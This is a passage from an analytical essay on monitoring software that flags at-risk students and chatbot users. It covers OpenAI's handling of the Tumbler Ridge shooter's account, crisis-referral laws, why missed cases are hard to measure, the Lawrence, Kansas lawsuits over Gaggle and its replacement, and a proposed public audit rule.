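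Her age at the time of the ban is less clear. She was quite possibly still a minor, because someone who was 18 in February 2026 was 17 the previous June unless her birthday fell in the few months before it. Her age would have made little difference to what OpenAI did, because the company had not yet introduced parental alerts or age prediction and could only notify the police or notify no one.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. Software detected the account, and the people who then reviewed it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page from a law firm critical of OpenAI, cites press reports that about a dozen employees looked at the activity and that some of them wanted to contact the police.

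The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT either. After the police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account. A ban without a referral can leave everyone worse informed if the user carries on where the company isn't monitoring them.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its referral criteria more flexible and would report the same account if it found it today. She said that work with outside experts on the criteria began "several months" before the shooting, but the shooting clearly added pressure. Within weeks the company had promised Canada a direct police contact, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

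### How one missed case lowers a threshold

Part of that change seems to correct a bad rule. Dropping the requirement improves the proxy, because people planning violence don't necessarily tell a chatbot whom they will attack and when, and a rule that requires those details will miss some of these people.

But OpenAI cannot work out from the shooting how readily to report users, because one attack doesn't show how many harmless people wrote similar things. Suppose reviewers see 1,000 accounts a year that look as worrying as the shooter's, and one belongs to a future attacker. Reporting them all would mean 999 needless police contacts. If the police would prevent the attack one time in four, reporting them all is worthwhile as long as an attack is at least about 4,000 times as bad as a needless contact. Many people would accept that for an attack that killed eight. If there are 100,000 such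 accounts and still one attacker, the attack would have to be about 400,000 times as bad, and the police could hardly visit everyone.

Like school districts, chatbot makers have more to fear from a missed case than from false alarms. In September 2026, British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for failing to warn the police. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026), a commentator's reading of the complaint, stresses that no court has tested the claims or ever applied a duty to warn the police to an AI company.

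According to Edelson, OpenAI told the Globe and Mail after the shooting that frequent referrals could cause "distress" to a young person if officers arrived unannounced. The strip search in Fairview suggests this was a fair concern, though it sounds weak next to eight deaths. The company has published a referral count for only one quarter, so it is impossible to say whether the looser criteria have led to more such visits.

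### What the law requires

CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, argues that restricting young people's access to chatbots would not establish what a company must do when its system detects alarming behaviour by a user of any age. After Tumbler Ridge, the Canadian government and OpenAI reportedly discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide whether to tell the police. People with some public accountability, rather than the company, would then set the threshold for reporting, but more strangers would see private conversations.

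American states have begun to require crisis protocols for chatbots. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services. California's broader companion-chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to have and publish a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm that includes referring the user to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that they are talking to software and should take a break. The law doesn't settle whether an age-prediction model's estimate counts as knowledge that a user is a minor.

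Both laws direct the message to the user, and neither requires a company to tell a parent or the police. Amara would see a hotline number, but her father might hear nothing. That rule is safer for a child who fears her parents, but it relies on a suicidal teenager to make the call.

From July 2027 California will also require operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. A high number could mean that many users were in crisis or that the detector was oversensitive. The count will leave out referrals a chatbot should have made but didn't. In Common Sense Media's tests after the teen version launched, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the referrals that psychiatrists had judged necessary.

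## Why outsiders can seldom check these systems

A count of alerts leaves out every child who was in danger but set off no alert. Nobody can work out a system's sensitivity without knowing how many of those children there were.

In the hypothetical district of 20,000 students, the detector flags 216 in a month, 16 of whom are in danger. It misses four others among the 19,784 students it doesn't flag. Staff talk to the flagged students and have no particular reason to talk to the rest. If one of the four goes to a counsellor on her own, the district will know of 17 students in danger and may conclude that the software caught 94 percent of them, when it actually caught 80 percent. Medical statisticians call this verification bias, which occurs when only people who test positive get the further check that reveals whether the test was right.

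An auditor could also assess unflagged students chosen at random, but to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the four, she would need a sample of about 10,400. If she assesses a share s of the unflagged students, her chance of missing all four is about (1 − s)⁴, which falls to 5 percent only when s reaches 53 percent. At half an hour each, the interviews would take 5,200 hours, and she would have to finish them within the month.

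A smaller audit could easily mislead people. Suppose she assesses 1,000 unflagged students and finds nobody in danger. If the detector had missed four students in the district, she would get this result about four times in five. But the result is also compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with almost 60 missed students. The detector would then have caught only about a fifth of those in danger, yet the district could truthfully announce that an independent expert had checked 1,000 students and found no missed cases.

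Even among flagged students, it is hard to tell afterwards who was in danger. If adults respond so well that none of the 216 comes to harm, then at the end of the month the 16 who were in danger look just like the 200 who were not. A critic could say that none of them would have come to harm anyway, and the vendor could say that its alerts prevented harm. A clinician who saw each student on the day of the alert could often tell which ones were in danger, though a student who is afraid of being sent to hospital may say she was joking.

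### Tests that get round part of the problem

An auditor who plants test messages already knows which ones should produce an alert. Common Sense Media checked ChatGPT's parental alerts this way. If a detector catches 80 percent of the messages that should produce an alert, a test with 300 of them would measure that rate to within about five percentage points.

Student journalists in Lawrence, Kansas, tested Gaggle. Smith's *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* reports that the software failed to detect test messages about self-harm. Smith gives no numbers, so the tests show that Gaggle misses some messages but not how often. According to The Budget, the students also discovered that Gaggle scans a teacher's file if a student writes in it.

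Outsiders can test a web filter much more easily than software that sends alerts, because a student can see when a filter blocks a page. The Markup (2024), a news outlet that investigates technology, invited students to try a handful of websites from their school computers and share the results. Alerts go to an administrator, so a student who types a test message and hears nothing can't tell whether the software missed it or somebody read the alert and closed it. If the software does flag the message, the police may come to her home, so a proper test needs the district's cooperation. The test messages also have to resemble what teenagers write, because a test that uses only explicit suicide notes will overstate how well the software works.

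Another approach is to check the cases just below the threshold. If the scores track risk, missed students should be more common there. Suppose three of the four missed students are among the 500 highest-scoring unflagged students. Assessing those 500 would find all three, while a random sample of 500 would have about a 10 percent chance of including any of the four. This method can't find a student who wrote nothing on her school account, and it doesn't work for a plain word list, which has no scores. It also requires strangers to read private writing that the software had not flagged.

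Researchers could also match alerts with hospital records, which Sumner and colleagues lacked in the Bark study. They would count how many of the students treated for self-harm had set off an alert beforehand. But when an alert leads to help that keeps a student out of hospital, that student doesn't appear in the records. Suppose the software flags 16 of 20 students in danger, a sensitivity of 80 percent, and every student in danger ends up in hospital unless somebody helps. If adults help half of the 16, the hospital treats 12 students, eight of them flagged, and the software's sensitivity appears to be 67 percent. If adults help all 16, the hospital treats only the four whom the software missed, and its sensitivity appears to be zero.

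Researchers could run the software on files students wrote before the district bought it, and compare its flags with hospital records from the same period. This would probably be the best available measure of missed cases, because no alert could have changed what happened to those students. But they would have to search years of children's writing and link it to the children's medical histories. Many parents would refuse, and those who agreed might not be typical.

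### Who has the data

All of these tests except the crudest planted messages need help from the vendor or the district. Budington asked the Lawrence district for any audits of Gaggle's effectiveness or bias, any attempts to check the company's marketing claims, and any investigation of reports that the software was biased. The district replied in September 2024 that it had no audits or investigations, and that its only relevant record was a summary of how many alerts it had received in each category. It added that it had "no examples of bias", but this is not very reassuring because it had not looked for any.

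The district evidently had more useful information than that, since the Associated Press later obtained enough to count the alerts that officials had judged to be nonissues. But nobody in the district seems to have used those judgements to test the product.

Lawrence forwarded the questions to Gaggle. A director at the company replied that it could not answer them fully "because of concerns about the disclosure of intellectual property". Gaggle has some reason to keep its methods private. A competitor could copy its word list, which *Beyond the Classroom* describes as proprietary, and students could learn which words to avoid. But a company can publish audit results, such as how many of 300 test messages its software caught, without revealing its word list or software.

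Gaggle offered two success stories and an Education Week survey instead of audits. The survey covered 723 educators from a national list and 209 Gaggle customers. Among Gaggle's users, 96 percent said it helped keep students safe from suicide or self-harm. Users also reported that their safety platforms had helped prevent a median of one suicide per 200 enrolled students over two years.

That last figure is as implausible as Gaggle's count of lives saved. In a district of 20,000 students, it would mean 100 prevented suicides in two years, when the national youth suicide rate implies about four deaths. A vendor that offers such a figure as evidence of effectiveness is choosing a measure that rises with the number of alerts, whether or not they are correct.

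Congress has had little more success than other outsiders in checking these systems. Senators Elizabeth Warren, Richard Blumenthal and Edward Markey questioned the industry in 2021, and Warren and Markey published a report in 2022 based on letters from four leading vendors. The report found that the companies did not know whether their software disproportionately flagged students from marginalised groups, according to CDT's *Members of Congress Release New Report on Risks of Student Activity Monitoring*.

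Vendors don't know whether their systems are biased partly because the data needed to check is split between them and the school districts. A company that reviews anonymous snippets may not know a student's race or whether she has a disability. Her district knows both, but it sees only the alerts the vendor passes on, not the flags the vendor discarded. Either could easily share its data with the other or with a researcher. As long as neither does, both can say they have seen no evidence of bias.

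### The Knight Institute's lawsuit

In theory, outsiders can use a public records request to get information even when an agency doesn't want to share it. In 2023 the Knight First Amendment Institute asked the Grapevine-Colleyville school district in Texas for records about its monitoring under the state's Public Information Act, according to the institute's *Knight Institute and SMU Law Clinic Seek Immediate Release of Records*. The district withheld the keywords and websites it monitors or blocks, citing an exception for computer network security and arguing that disclosure would expose its network to threats.

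The Knight First Amendment Institute sued in March 2025. Its lawyer, Jennifer Jones, wrote that the district had given no reason to think that openness about student surveillance would cause a security incident. The district's argument is more plausible for some records than for others. A full list of blocked sites might help somebody find a gap in the filter, but it is harder to see how an intruder could use the fact that a school looks for the word "suicide".

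On 12 March 2026 the trial court denied the Knight First Amendment Institute's motion for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, and granted the school district's. The institute's *Knight Institute v. Grapevine-Colleyville Independent School District* now lists the case as concluded. The institute had spent about three years on the dispute. A trial court's decision doesn't bind other courts, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation got detailed GoGuardian data from several districts by asking for it. But districts that don't want to answer such requests now have an example of an argument that worked.

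### Nine students sue in Lawrence

Students have made the longest-running attempt to examine one of the systems that monitor them. In April 2024 the Lawrence district removed the monitoring software Gaggle from about 160 devices used by journalism students, after they argued that administrators could read their unpublished reporting. The students say the district never honoured the exemption. On 1 August 2025 nine current and former students sued in federal court, alleging that the monitoring violates the First Amendment, which protects speech and the press, and the Fourth, which forbids unreasonable searches.

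The first dispute was over whether Lawrence High School's newspaper, The Budget, could cover the case. The principal, Quentin Rials, had allegedly told the paper's adviser that it could not. According to the court's *Memorandum and Order* (2025), the plaintiffs asked on 15 August for an emergency order against the ban. Four days later, Judge Kathryn Vratil declined to issue one but noted that the district had already withdrawn the ban and that Kansas law protects journalism advisers who stand by their students, as The Budget's *Victory court notes journalism advisers legal protections* (2025) reports. Rials later declared that students were free to report on any topic.

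On 27 October the district asked Vratil to dismiss the case, partly because it no longer used Gaggle. The superintendent, Jeanice Swift, swore in an affidavit that the contract had expired. None of the filings mentioned that the district was now monitoring students with ManagedMethods, a similar product, and the public learned this from reporters.

The school board did not vote on the change. ManagedMethods cost $14,700 for the year, and only purchases above $20,000 need the board's approval, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote* (2025). Swift said the switch saved about $38,700 a year. The board's president, G.R. Gordon-Ross, said members "were kept apprised" and that the decision was within the administration's authority.

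Saving money is a good reason to change vendors, but the change made the district's best evidence out of date. The new monitoring may be narrower, since a district memo limits it to self-harm, threats or violence, and inappropriate images in students' Google accounts. The new vendor also uses different models, thresholds and reviewers, so the finding that almost two-thirds of Gaggle's alerts were nonissues is weak evidence about the alerts that Lawrence gets now, and anyone who wants to know whether the new software is better needs new evidence.

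### A request for the missing records

Three days after the district's filing, two student journalists asked for contracts, invoices, settings and internal messages about the switch. The Kansas Open Records Act gives a public agency three business days to hand over records, refuse with a legal reason, or explain the delay and give a date. The district replied the next day that the request was under review. In November the plaintiffs amended their lawsuit to add a claim over the missing response. *Students allege open records violations in amended lawsuit* (The Lawrence Times, 2025) reports that the amended complaint also describes a father who tried to opt his son out of Gaggle and was told by officials that he could not.

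In its next substantial reply, on 30 January 2026, the district supplied some invoices and quoted $12,815 to process the rest, including lawyers' time at $200 an hour. Barbara Tholen, a former adviser to the newspaper, told The Budget (2026) that she could not recall the district charging students for a request in 15 years.

The district also said it had no document matching the request for a ManagedMethods contract, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Students suing the school district over Gaggle seek court order*. The service may run on the vendor's standard terms. If so, the district presumably negotiated no terms about accuracy, false alarms or audits, and outsiders would have no such promises to check.

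The Lawrence Times made a request similar to the students' and, after three months, also got a bill of nearly $13,000. When it asked for much less, the price fell to nearly $1,500. The district's lawyer, Alan Rupe, said the requests were "quite extensive" and that estimating the work took time.

### The district's defence

The district argues that the Children's Internet Protection Act permitted its monitoring and "perhaps even required" it. It says the students had no reasonable expectation of privacy on platforms the school owns, so there was no unlawful search. It also denies restricting anyone's speech. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district acknowledges quiet switch from Gaggle in court documents*, the district says the software only flagged material and held it temporarily, and that some of it could be obscene, threatening or otherwise unprotected. Students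 who objected could use Microsoft 365, which the district also provides and doesn't monitor.

The district's strongest argument is probably the one about privacy. The Supreme Court has given schools more room to search than the police have, and in *Vernonia School District v. Acton* (1995) it allowed random drug tests of student athletes whom nobody suspected of anything. But a urine test for a few drugs reveals much less than years of essays, emails and drafts. The students also say the monitoring reached their personal phones and computers.

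The Microsoft argument helps the district on free speech but weakens its case for scanning. If federal law required this kind of scanning, the district could hardly leave a second platform with "equivalent capabilities" unscanned. And if the purpose is to find students in danger, they can avoid detection by using a different word processor. Those students would be false negatives too, and a better detector would not find them.

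The district argued that the students were trying to use records requests to get around a pause in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must give the other its evidence. The individual officials had claimed immunity, which is meant to spare them discovery and trial until a judge rules on the claim. The district's concern is reasonable in general, because a plaintiff could use a records request to obtain what the court had put on hold. But it was a weaker reason for ignoring a newspaper that was not part of the lawsuit.

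### The rulings of 2026

On 8 April 2026 Vratil ruled that the district had broken the open records law. She found that discovery was not paused when the students made their requests, and that the district could have formally refused them if it thought it had grounds.

The same day, she dismissed the claims against the school board, Rials and an assistant principal, Greg Farley. She also dismissed requests by students who had graduated for an order against the monitoring, because it no longer affected them, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law*. The First and Fourth Amendment claims against the district continue. The change of vendor did not end them, because the defendants otherwise "have not ceased or altered their challenged behavior", according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record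 requests from plaintiffs*.

The ruling on graduates makes it hard for students to act as a check on these systems. A junior who sues over monitoring will probably have left school before a trial, and a younger student must then take her place for the case to change anything.

Vratil gave the district until 13 April to describe its searches and justify anything it withheld. It asked for more time, and she refused, writing that she had "no sympathy" if its staff had to work that weekend. The district produced no records by the deadline, then sent about 1,800 documents the next evening, all stamped confidential under a protective order that no judge had signed. It called the stamp "simply a request" to avoid accidental disclosure. Some pages contained students' email addresses, which posed a real privacy risk, but the law made the district responsible for removing them.

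In June, Judge Vratil found that the district had not acted in good faith. Swift had testified that the district was worried about students' privacy, the unusual size of the requests and their effect on the lawsuit. Vratil replied that the law lets an agency redact private details or object that a request is too burdensome, and that the district had done neither in time. She called its response "drawn out, hollow and perplexing" and found evidence that officials were concerned with managing public perception, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students*.

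On 27 July she ordered the district to pay $112,425 in lawyers' fees and $1,055 in costs, a total nearly eight times what ManagedMethods cost for the year. The district had objected to the hourly rates and the number of hours, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees* (2026).

The constitutional claims are still undecided. At the end of September, Schneider (2026) reported in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* that the case was continuing, and the jury trial is set for 4 January 2027. A verdict would settle whether Lawrence may search its students' accounts this way, but not how often the software is right. The records might help somebody find that out.

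### What an audit rule would need

Warren and Markey recommended that the federal government look for ways to track how monitoring affects students in protected groups. A state or a school board could do much of this by requiring every district to publish the same few numbers each year.

A district would first need to count alerts by category, so that swearing and suicide aren't counted together. It would also need counts at each stage, from the automatic flags to the alerts that reach the school, because human review can hide a very inaccurate detector. For each alert, staff would record whether it was a misreading, alarming words without any danger, a real problem already being handled or a case that needed action. They would also record any discipline, police contact or hospital visit that followed. The district would break the totals down by race, disability and first language, but not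 by sexual orientation, because that could out students.

The rule would also need a log giving the date of each change to a category, word list, threshold, model or vendor, and the name of the person who approved it. This would help outsiders judge, for example, whether Lawrence's adjustments to Gaggle caused the fall in its alerts. The vendor would have to report its own updates, because a district may not notice when a new model replaces the old one.

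None of these counts would show how often the system misses students at risk. To measure that, the rule would also have to require test messages, written with help from teenagers and clinicians and sent from accounts that the vendor can't identify as tests. Someone at the district would need to know about each test so that no one sends an ambulance in response.

Privacy is a serious objection to publishing detailed figures, because some of the numbers would be very small. If reviewers in the 20,000-student district pass on 54 alerts a month, that is about 650 a year. Five categories, four outcomes and six groups of students make 120 combinations, with an average of five or six alerts in each. Some would contain a single student, whom classmates could probably identify. The district could reduce this risk by publishing separate tables instead of one combined table and hiding any number below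 10. The state could add up the figures from many districts, which would also make it easier to distinguish a real gap between groups from chance.

At two minutes per alert, recording the outcomes of 650 alerts would take only about 22 hours a year, and most vendors already sell a dashboard for tracking responses. Reconstructing the same information later takes much more work, as Lawrence found when it had to search nearly 27,000 items. Planted tests would take more resources than recording outcomes, and a small district might need to share them with neighbouring districts. Assessing unflagged students would take far more, so a rule that required every district to do it would probably fail.

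Vendors and districts may also object that publication would help students evade the software. That is a good reason to show the word lists only to an auditor, but publishing a table of outcomes wouldn't help anyone avoid an alert.

Vendors and districts could also evade the rule. A vendor judged only on false alarms can improve its score by raising the threshold and missing more children, so the results of the planted tests would have to appear beside the false alarm rate. A district could lower the rate by labeling fewer alerts nonissues, so an outside reader should check a sample of its decisions. The rule should apply to any software that scans students' work, whatever it costs. If it applied only to purchases that need a board vote, Lawrence's $14,700 replacement for Gaggle would have been exempt.
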